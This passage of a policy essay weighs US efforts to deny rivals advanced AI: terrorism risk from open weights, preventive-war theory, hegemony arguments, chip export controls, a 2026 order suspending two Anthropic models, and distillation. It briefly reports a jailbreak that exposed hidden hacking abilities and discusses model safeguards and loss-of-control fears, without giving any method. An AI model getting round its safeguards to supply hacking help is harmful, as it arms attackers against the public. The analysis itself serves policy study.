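The last part of the pillar is safeguards on models that the public can use. These include training models to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and checking the identity of scientists who need access to dangerous material. Governments would test the safeguards, since much of the relevant weapons knowledge is secret. Developers would be partly liable if someone used their model to cause great harm.

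Safeguards on a closed model may also limit what others can copy from it. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's model Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation could explain why K3 does worse at hacking than on general tests. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Moonshot would have had few answers to those requests to copy. If so, the filters kept some hacking ability out of an open-weight model as well as away from Anthropic's customers.

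Chip tracking and weight security mainly keep *n* down, while safeguards lower *p*. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect any of these measures to last forever. They want the measures to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

### Whether the argument covers state projects

Preventing terrorism is a good reason to keep dangerous models away from non-state groups and to control the release of the most dangerous open weights, but it is a much weaker reason to stop another state from building a model and guarding it well.

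Suppose ten states have a dangerous system and France becomes the eleventh. With the illustrative numbers above, the yearly risk rises from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent. If France then published the system's weights and a thousand groups could use them, the risk would rise to about 63 per cent. Almost all of the added risk comes from publication, so an agreement not to publish would remove most of it and let France keep its system.

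To justify blocking France outright, Washington would have to show that France was likely to publish the model, lose it to thieves or hand it to terrorists, and that helping France guard the model would not be enough. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped secure weapons material in Russia through the Nunn–Lugar programme rather than trying to take away all of the country's nuclear material. Hendrycks and colleagues want Washington to encourage Beijing to safeguard its AI chips in the same spirit. Blocking a state could increase the danger if it pushed that state to hide its project or rely on smugglers.

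Hendrycks and colleagues mostly respect this limit. They advise superpowers not to try to be the only states with capable AI. They do expect states to sabotage a rival's most ambitious projects, but their argument is based on the danger that the rival would dominate those states or lose control of its AI, and terrorism plays little part in it.

The paper's inclusion of small pariah states is harder to justify on counter-terrorism grounds alone. North Korea has stolen billions through hacking, as the paper notes, so the fear of misuse is reasonable. But a pariah state, unlike a scattered terrorist group, has territory and leaders that others can threaten. The case for blocking it depends on whether deterrence would fail, which the paper doesn't examine separately for states.

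If a Chinese company is likely to publish whatever it builds, slowing that company also delays when terrorists can download its models. Export controls on chips could then serve counter-terrorism even though they target a state. This argument would be much weaker if Chinese companies stopped publishing their models. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Chinese developers seemed to be keeping their best models private, although Moonshot published K3 that summer.

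### Whether counter-terrorism is a cover for other aims

Sceptics can reasonably suspect that warnings about terrorism are meant to protect American sales or power. When CAISI's DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The same NIST announcement listed DeepSeek's weak safeguards alongside its higher costs, which may put off customers but have nothing to do with terrorism.

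Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since it sells closed models that compete with free Chinese ones. It cites the 94 per cent figure and the assessment of Kimi K2.5 to argue for policies that could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It also wants democracies to supply the AI that the rest of the world uses. Anthropic calls the Kimi assessment independent, but Nexairi reports that some of its researchers were affiliated with the Anthropic Fellows Program.

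A commercial motive doesn't make a finding false, and other researchers can check this one by downloading K2.5 and repeating the retraining. CAISI has also published results that favour a Chinese company, finding that GLM-5.2 is probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. Anthropic's point about disclosure doesn't depend on its motives either. By its count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

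The best evidence of a policy's purpose would be how it treats equally dangerous American and foreign models. A rule against publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist would bind Meta or OpenAI as much as Moonshot. A ban on Chinese models alone could make sense as protection against backdoors or propaganda, but it would do little against terrorism, because terrorists would still be free to download an American model of the same ability.

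If a foreign developer removed the danger and the restrictions stayed, that would also suggest that terrorism was not the main reason for them. Suppose Moonshot kept its next model closed, checked its customers and let outside inspectors test its safeguards. A government worried mainly about terrorism would have reason to ease the restrictions, while one that wanted to protect its companies or its lead would look for another reason to keep them.

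Spending is another clue to a government's motives. Governments can make attacks harder by repairing old software in power stations or screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would help against a terrorist using any country's model, but would do little to hold back a foreign competitor. A government that neglected them while tightening restrictions on Chinese companies would have trouble convincing others that terrorism was its main concern.

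## Preserving hegemony as a reason for denial

A careful foreign government that guards its AI models well adds little to the risk of terrorism. It could still worry the United States, because a stronger rival can demand more in disputes over trade, territory or technical standards without attacking anyone. A state that wants to remain the strongest power therefore has a reason to block even a safe and well-guarded project.

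### Being ahead, hegemony and decisive strategic advantage

Being six to eight months ahead of China in AI does not by itself make the United States a hegemon. A hegemon also needs other countries to follow its rules, which takes money, alliances and some acceptance from those countries as well as military strength. Even then it doesn't always get its way. In 1998 the United States had no serious rival, but it could not keep India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons.

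A decisive strategic advantage goes much further than hegemony. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for one actor's lead in technology and other areas "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Mateusz, *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*). A hegemon still has to bargain with rivals that could hurt it, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage would not, because no rival could resist or retaliate.

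Against a nuclear power, that would mean overcoming its nuclear weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) mentions cyberattacks that could completely disable a country's ability to strike back. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), some analysts also worry that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make it possible to intercept every incoming missile. Other analysts are less worried, and all of these possibilities are still forecasts.

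A leading country may lose very little if its lead shrinks by a few months. If it loses its hegemony, it has to accept worse terms from others, and if a rival gains a decisive advantage, it has nothing left to bargain with. Mateusz notes that for years, people talked about an "AI race" without making clear whether the prize was world domination or ordinary economic success.

### Why a declining leader might act early

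Preventive action means acting against a rival now because it will probably be stronger later, whereas pre-emption responds to an attack that seems imminent. Preventive war is puzzling because fighting harms both sides. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* illustrates the puzzle with two imaginary states. If Strongland has an 80 per cent chance of beating Weakville, they could split whatever is in dispute roughly 80 to 20 and both avoid the harm of a war.

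The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explains why such a deal can fail when power is shifting, even if each state knows exactly how strong the other is and neither wants a war. The rising state may promise not to demand more once it is stronger, but there is no world government to hold it to that promise. The declining state can foresee this and may prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

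In Fearon's model, state A is rising and state B is declining. They are dividing something worth 1 in each period, and a benefit that comes one period later is worth only δ as much, where δ is between 0 and 1. A's chance of winning a war is *p*₁ in the first period and *p*₂ in every later one, and a war costs B an amount *c*. If B fights at once, it can expect

(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − δ) − *c*.

If B waits, the most it can hope for is everything in the first period and then whatever A leaves it:

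1 + δ(1 − *x*₂)/(1 − δ), where A's later demand *x*₂ is *p*₂ + *c*(1 − δ).

Fighting is better for B when the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

So a large expected rise in A's power makes war more attractive to B, and a high cost of war makes it less so.

Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism behind coups and civil wars, and his model leads to a simpler condition. Suppose a war would destroy a fraction *d* of what is at stake, and the rival's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ. If both states value the future almost as much as the present, the declining state prefers to fight when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. For a rise of 30 percentage points, it prefers to fight only if war would destroy less than about 23 per cent of the stakes. A nuclear war would destroy far more than that. Export rules would destroy much less, but the argument applies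 to them only if they can secure the leader's position as winning a war might.

Fearon stresses that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, not necessarily an attack. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. If Iraq had kept Kuwait and taken Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but its control of so much oil would have given it a lot of leverage. Similarly, Washington could want to hold back Chinese AI just because it expects a stronger China to drive harder bargains, even if it does not expect China to attack.

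The theory has some historical support. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing strength, which made them more willing to risk a war. But Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, because the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

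*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that rapid shifts in power usually come from military investment. A rival that can see the investment can deter it with a threat. War becomes more likely when states can hide what they are building, and a state may then attack a country that wasn't arming at all, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. AI companies can keep their best models private for months, so a rival government may have to guess how capable those models are.

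The theory gives whichever state expects to become weaker a reason to act. If the American lead is growing, that state is China, which objects to American hegemony in any case. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks whether the United States could credibly promise not to "trample" its rivals if it gained a decisive advantage. It concludes that this would be hard if the rivals were confident that Washington would gain and use such an advantage, but more feasible if they were unsure. Fearon mentions an older remedy, in which a rising state gives away part of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. Washington could similarly share some of its AI capability with Beijing, but that would shrink the lead it was trying to keep.

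### When denial is worth its cost

Suppose the leader has a share of 0.7 in whatever it and its rival are competing over, and that this would fall to 0.4 if the rival built an equally capable system. Let *q* be the chance that the rival succeeds if nobody hinders it, and *p* the chance that denial stops a rival that would otherwise have succeeded. (These letters had other meanings in the earlier formulas.) Without denial, the leader's expected loss is *q* times the fall in its share. With denial, the rival succeeds only with probability *q*(1 − *p*), so the expected loss is *q*(1 − *p*) times the fall. The difference is the gain from denial, and the leader should deny if

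*p* × *q* × (fall in the leader's share) > cost of denial.

With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.5, the leader's expected share is 0.55 without denial and 0.64 with it, a gain of 0.09. The table compares this case with two in which export rules work less well. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Measure | Gain | Cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export rules that can stop the rival | 0.09 | 0.02 | Yes |
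| A military strike with the same chance of success | 0.09 | 0.20 | No |
| Export rules that can only delay the rival by two years | 0.009 | 0.02 | No |
| Export rules that make the rival try harder | 0.006 | 0.02 | No |

The third row treats the shares as averages over 20 years. A two-year delay protects the leader for only a tenth of that time, so the gain is a tenth as large. In the last row, the rival responds to the export rules by investing heavily in its own chips. Its chance of success if the rules don't stop it rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the chance that they stop it falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The leader's expected share is then 0.556, hardly better than the 0.55 it would have had by doing nothing.

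A delay can be worth as much as a permanent stop if the leader uses the time to make its lead permanent. If two more years would let the United States do that, the gain in the third row would go back up to 0.09. If China would catch up two years later anyway, the United States would have given up 0.02 to gain 0.009. The case for blocking China with measures that only delay it therefore depends heavily on whether a temporary lead can become a permanent one.

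The rule also leaves out the risk of provoking a war. If the leader would lose everything in a war, even the export rules in the first row would not be worthwhile if they carried more than about an 11 per cent chance of one. The rule measures only shares, so a leader with a bigger share of a ruined world would seem to have done well.

### Whether a few months could be decisive

The official American case for staying ahead was fairly modest at first. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, from September 2022, Sullivan named protecting the country's technology advantages as one of four priorities. He expected a few technologies to matter far more than the rest over the coming decade, and he included AI and advanced chips because they drive both economic growth and military modernisation. This is a reason to protect a few important industries, even if none of them would bring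 world domination.

In a later essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan wrote that American policy had long treated China as a copycat and assumed that the American lead was durable, "perhaps even self-sustaining", an assumption he questions. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said the United States should "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to keep the competition from turning into conflict. He thinks this approach could work even with very powerful AI. On this view, the United States would try to maintain its lead while managing a continuing rivalry.

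Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991 (*Situational Awareness*, 2024). Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology.

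Aschenbrenner assumes that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, about ten times the usual speed, so a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress. At that speed, today's lead of six to eight months would be worth five to seven years. He adds that even a few months could be decisive in an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly build better AI systems.

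Iraq in 1991 had no nuclear weapons, whereas China has hundreds. Aschenbrenner responds that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each missile that got through. But the United States would need to be sure that nearly all of this would work the first time, because a handful of surviving warheads could destroy several cities. An American president might never have that confidence, even with far better technology.

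Another difficulty is that a small lead may not be decisive. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a rival only slightly behind may be able to defend itself. They accept that very advanced AI might be decisive against a country that has only today's AI, but the rival will have made progress too. They add that AI companies can't currently stop a determined state from stealing their models. Aschenbrenner also expects China to steal the key algorithms, or even the weights of a finished system, unless American companies become much more secure, so by his account being first would not be enough.

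He also values the lead as a safety margin. He thinks that with a two-year lead, the United States could stop for six months at a critical moment to make sure it could control its systems, but that with a two-month lead it would almost certainly rush ahead. This argument doesn't require a decisive advantage, so the objections above don't apply to it. It does require the leader to use its lead for safety, and because American companies also compete with each other, a lead over China would remove only part of the pressure to hurry.

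*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, uses the premises of the argument for racing to argue against it. The paper assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. According to Mateusz's summary, if Beijing believes this too, the race may give it a reason to strike first. Beijing will try harder to stop Washington from building superintelligence first if it expects the advantage to be larger.

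### The "entente" strategy

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more diplomatic case for an AI lead. His "entente" is a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to accept the same offer than to keep competing. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

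The MIT researcher Max Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars*, calls the strategy a delusion. He thinks researchers are closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do essentially all mental tasks at least as well as people, than to knowing how to control it. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but this would in his view be a "suicide race", in which both sides lose as soon as either one finishes. In terms of the rule above, the leader would gain nothing from a larger share.

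Tegmark wants countries to go ahead with "tool AI" that people can control, under national safety standards like those for drugs and aircraft. Companies could not deploy AGI until they had shown, with numbers, that the risk was very low. He expects the United States and China to gain far more from this than either could by dominating the other.

Tegmark's argument is more persuasive the higher the chance of losing control of AGI. If that chance is high, he is right that there is no prize to win. Someone who thinks it is fairly low, and who fears a permanent dictatorship more, could accept most of his reasoning and still want to race. Tegmark also says that the entente "virtually guarantees" that China will race as well, but Amodei's plan is to keep China from getting the chips it would need, whatever it wants to do. If that worked, the democracies could slow down without falling behind, though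 if it failed, they would be in the close race that Tegmark fears.

In a critique from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz breaks the case for racing into four claims. Mateusz uses "DSA-AI" to mean AI that would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

1. It is possible to build DSA-AI.
2. It would be good for the United States to have it first.
3. The United States can build it soon enough to justify the investment.
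4. Racing to build it is the best American strategy, even after other countries react.

People usually argue about the fourth claim and take the others for granted. Mateusz doesn't dispute that DSA-AI is possible in principle, and focuses on whether the United States could build it soon. Powerful countries often fail to impose their will on much weaker ones, as the United States did in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and its lead over China is far smaller than its lead over those countries was. But those wars were attempts to decide who governed a country. A hegemon only needs its rivals to accept its terms, which is easier, so these examples count more against world domination than against hegemony.

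Mateusz also argues that nobody knows how quickly AI systems could improve themselves, or where the improvement would stop. This is still true, although companies have started using AI to develop AI. Anthropic, for example, wrote in May 2026 that it increasingly uses AI to help train new models.

In the most original part of the critique, Mateusz asks what Washington would do with a lead that is large but not decisive. The United States did not launch a nuclear attack on Moscow in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union was catching up, or attack Pyongyang in the early 2000s. Mateusz concludes that if the United States would be just as unwilling to attack China, racing for this kind of lead is pointless.

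This goes too far. Mateusz allows that such a lead could improve America's bargaining position, and in Fearon's theory a better bargaining position is what a state is trying to protect. But the two cases fit the rule above. In both, the United States faced a rival that was growing stronger and would have lost too much by striking. A large lead in AI might not change that.

### A lead of 12 to 24 months

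Anthropic developed Amodei's idea in its May 2026 paper, which describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington has tightened its chip controls and stopped most distillation by Chinese companies. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American companies release in 2028. In the other, Washington has left the controls as they were or loosened them. Chinese models are only a few months behind and win customers around the world because they are cheap.

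Anthropic thinks the lead can grow because China lacks compute. It cites an estimate that the chips made by the Chinese company Huawei will have 4 per cent of the total processing power of Nvidia's in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Researchers with more compute can run more experiments and find better methods, and AI systems will do more and more of this research. An advantage in chips could therefore become a lasting advantage in AI.

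The paper predicts an "ongoing contest for advantage" rather than a race with a finish line. It argues that democracies should be able to get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states, which would be close to hegemony, with the United States leading a coalition.

If China stayed 12 to 24 months behind indefinitely, the lead could be worth more than the single two-year delay in the table suggests, because the United States would always have the newer system. That could matter a great deal in hacking, where attackers and defenders keep trying to outdo each other. But if an ability is dangerous at a fixed level, such as designing a particular weapon, China would still get it a year or two later.

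Anthropic would benefit commercially from the policies it asks for. Tighter chip controls and action against distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors, and government support for exports of American AI would help it sell its own products. In its preferred future, Chinese AI companies find few customers outside a small group of autocracies. Anthropic suggests that Chinese officials who call export controls futile are probably trying to influence American policy, and readers can reasonably suspect Anthropic of the same.

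The paper points out that Chinese executives say a shortage of chips is holding them back, even though they have good reason to play down their difficulties. This supports the claim that the controls are hurting China now, but not the claim that they will keep it behind permanently. Anthropic says there is little evidence that China's efforts to make its own chips will threaten the American lead, while Graylin thinks denial has sped up those efforts. Mateusz also expects China to become less dependent on foreign suppliers eventually.

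According to Anthropic, the American lead won't last unless Washington protects it. In its second scenario, China nearly catches up through smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation, helped by weak enforcement and looser American chip controls. A lasting lead would therefore need constant enforcement, which would make the cost in the rule above an ongoing one for Washington.

### Whether defending democracy and preserving hegemony are one motive

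Supporters of a lasting lead usually say they want to protect freedom. Katzke and Futerman observe that people who argue for racing to superintelligence talk about preventing an adversary from gaining a decisive advantage, rather than about expansion or hegemony. But Tegmark reports that some supporters of the entente strategy privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

Public and private statements can't settle which motive drives American policy toward China. China is both the main threat to America's position and a dictatorship, so both motives lead to the same policy. They lead to different policies only in other cases.

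Suppose that India, a democracy, were about to match the United States. If Washington cares about its own share, a fall from 0.7 to 0.4 is just as bad as it would be with China, and the gain from blocking is still 0.09. If it cares only about keeping power away from dictatorships, it loses nothing when India gains and has no reason to block it. If the United States itself became a dictatorship, a government that wanted hegemony would still want to keep its lead, but anyone trying to protect democracy would want that lead to disappear.

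Many supporters see hegemony as a means of protecting democracy. Aschenbrenner says "we owe our peace and freedom to American economic and military preeminence". This is a serious historical argument, but it implies that the lead is valuable only while it protects peace and freedom. He also says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants different values to be able to flourish. That is a good reason to stop China from dominating the world, but also to worry about a decisive American advantage, since he admits that anyone with such power would find it terribly hard to resist using it. Mateusz adds that the power could end up with a small group of officials and AI developers, who might erode democracy at home.

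Anthropic's paper mixes the motives of protecting democracy and preserving American hegemony. Anthropic says it is concerned about authoritarian systems, but the paper refers sometimes to a lead for democracies and sometimes to an American one. In the future Anthropic prefers, all the frontier AI companies are in the United States. If some were in France, Japan or India, democracy would be at least as safe, but American hegemony would be weaker.

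The two motives also differ in how much of a lead would be enough. Someone defending democracy could be satisfied once democratic countries were able to deter attacks and resist pressure, but someone preserving hegemony would have less reason to stop there. The officials Qian spoke to treated a larger lead as always better, which fits the goal of preserving hegemony, although a government that didn't know how much was enough might do the same.

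Washington's treatment of its allies would be more revealing. Under Amodei's entente, they would get a share of the benefits of AI, which could mean no more than access to American models. Letting them build their own frontier models would make the coalition of democracies harder to defeat or intimidate, but it would also make them less dependent on the United States.

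## How the United States turns its lead into denial, and whether it works

To stop others from building AI, the United States has to withhold something they need, because having better models does not by itself stop anyone. It has tried withholding both chips and finished models. Chips matter more, because they pass through a handful of companies that Washington can command or persuade.

### Chokepoints in the chip supply chain

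A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they can cut others off. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how states use chokepoints. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. In 2012, for example, the payment-messaging company SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under Western pressure, which made it much harder for Iran to get paid for its oil. Farrell and Newman stress that, besides having the hub on its territory, a state needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders.

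American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and Nvidia is far ahead of the rest. These companies mostly own no chip factories, so a manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, makes the chips on silicon wafers with lithography machines, which use light to print tiny circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Almost all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

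Most of these companies are not American, so Washington needs a way to control what foreign companies export. Its foreign direct product rule extends US export law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or tools. Since nearly every advanced chip factory uses some of these, a Taiwanese factory can need an American licence to ship a chip to China. Washington also depends on allied governments. Japan and the Netherlands have tightened their own rules on exporting chipmaking technology, according to BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland (BOFIT 2026).

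A shortage at any one step limits the whole chain. Huawei can design AI chips, but Miller argues in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that Huawei can't make enough of them without ASML's best machines. Even with those machines, it would still need the memory.

### The chip rules and their stated motives

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, released the first broad export controls on 7 October 2022 (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). They covered advanced computing chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* calls them the biggest shift in decades in US policy on exporting technology to China. The controls set performance thresholds, and Nvidia began selling chips that fell just below them. In October 2023 the bureau closed that gap, extended the controls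 to countries in the Middle East, and restricted sales to Chinese companies' operations abroad.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to limit China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". Its aim had broadened by December 2024, when it restricted high-bandwidth memory. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the new rules as meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry. Both the earlier and later aims concern a rival state's power and have little to do with terrorism.

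The Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule, in the last week of the Biden administration. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with terms that varied by tier of country. It also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the purpose was to keep advanced AI from "malicious actors" while supplying countries and companies that accepted security conditions. This rule fit the counter-terrorism argument more closely than any other chip rule, but it would also have given Washington a say over how much AI most of the world could build.

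In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and American allies. The administration promised a replacement but took 18 months to produce it. In the meantime, companies in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese customers over the internet.

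The administration then loosened the direct controls as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences to sell certain chips to China. Since January, they have considered each application separately. The change covers Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not its best. The conditions in the Federal Register suggest that officials wanted to protect both American supply and national security. Sales of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of its sales for use in the United States, and they must not take supply or factory capacity away from American customers. Chinese buyers also have to stop banned parties from using the chips remotely.

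The cap on volume protects America's lead over China. It makes no sense as a defence against a small group, which could do harm with far fewer chips than the cap allows.

On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance confirming that the 2023 license requirement for advanced chips still applied to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company operated. Some exporters had wondered whether the end of the AI Diffusion rule freed them to sell to Chinese-owned companies abroad. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), says the guidance closed that ambiguity. It left a larger one open, because a Chinese company that could not buy chips in Malaysia could apparently still rent them there.

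The replacement rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers rented computing power. According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* equates to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling, though it exempts many sales to American companies there. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion rule, including the control on model weights.

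The bureau now says that renting computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, but the legal basis for this may be weak. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had previously told companies that its regulations did not cover such rentals. The bureau had also asked Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* ridicules the bureau's new position.

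The stated motives for the November rule differ slightly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the rule, which aims to stop foreign actors from using American computing power to "threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and help protect America's lead in the AI race.

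Politics also affected the timing. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule came out just as President Trump began a trip to China, and after reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale reads this unusual statement as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

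### The order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government blocked access to two finished Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards that limited its use for hacking. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, so Anthropic gave it to fewer customers.

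On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department that barred it from giving any foreign national access to its Fable and Mythos models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic said the order was so broad that it had to turn both models off for everyone. Its less powerful models stayed available.

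Separating Americans from foreigners would have been difficult because many people use Anthropic's models through another company's software, without an Anthropic account. Greenberg Traurig warns that companies might have to block foreign staff from every internal tool or automated system that sends requests to a restricted model. The firm knows of no earlier case of the United States applying export controls to a particular frontier model.

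Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in detail, but that officials had told the company about a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and believed it would unlock the hidden hacking abilities in only one instance. It also thought the same technique would get similar results from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such order. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

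The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, according to CNA. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and to strengthen American leadership in AI. In the statements CNA quotes, neither Lutnick nor Anthropic mentions any conditions on the full release.

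Washington's motives for the order are hard to work out. Fear of misuse explains its timing, since officials acted after learning of a jailbreak that exposed hacking abilities, but does not explain its terms. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could, while a British bank trying to fix its own software was no threat. If the danger was a weak safeguard, the order should also have covered other models with the same weakness.

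The goal of preserving hegemony better explains why the order excluded allies, because a state that wants to be the only one with a powerful capability has to keep it from friends too. But the order would have hurt the American lead. It locked some Anthropic researchers out of their own company's best models, and the critic Gary Marcus, whom Kahn quotes, expected it to persuade Chinese-born researchers to return to China. It also gave every foreign customer a reason to look for a supplier that Washington could not cut off. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, found it absurd that the same government favoured selling advanced chips to China while banning Britain from using American models.

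Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company asked the Pentagon for limits on their use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Kahn reports that some people therefore saw the later order as more punishment, and Ball said he couldn't tell whether it was that or extreme concern for national security.

The odd terms may also simply reflect the law that officials had available. Export control law regulates what foreigners may receive, so officials who wanted to withdraw a model quickly may have used it even though nationality had little to do with the danger. The quick reversal fits this explanation better than a plan to keep the models from the rest of the world. It suggests that officials issued the order because they feared misuse, and that it looked like an attack on allies because of the law they used. Other governments could not know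 this at the time, and they saw that Washington could cut them off overnight.

The US government has since controlled access in less dramatic ways. CNA reports that OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and first gave it only to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked having the government choose his customers.

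### Measures against distillation

Chip rules do nothing to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats distillation as one way Chinese developers try to get around their shortage of chips.

The American government has mainly responded with accusations. The Spectator Australia's *China's theft of American AI tech is becoming more brazen* (2026) reports that in April the White House accused Beijing of "industrial-scale" theft of know-how from American AI companies. China has rejected such claims. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, some American policymakers have also discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models, and a source at a leading Chinese company said developers there were worried about it. Those companies might lose American users under a ban, but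 it would not stop them from copying.

For now, AI companies do most of the practical work of stopping copiers. They can check customers' identities, look for accounts that send suspiciously systematic questions, and hide the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. But a determined copier can spread its questions over many accounts or buy access through a middleman, and the companies can't make their answers useless for training without making them worse for customers. The June order would have shut out foreign copiers completely, but only by shutting out all foreign customers.

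Distillation greatly shortens America's lead. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) summarises an analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours tighter controls. The IFP found that without distillation, America's advantage in training compute, about 16 to 1, would be worth about 13 months, roughly twice the present lead. Its analysis comes close to ChinaTalk's estimate.

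### Whether the controls hold China back

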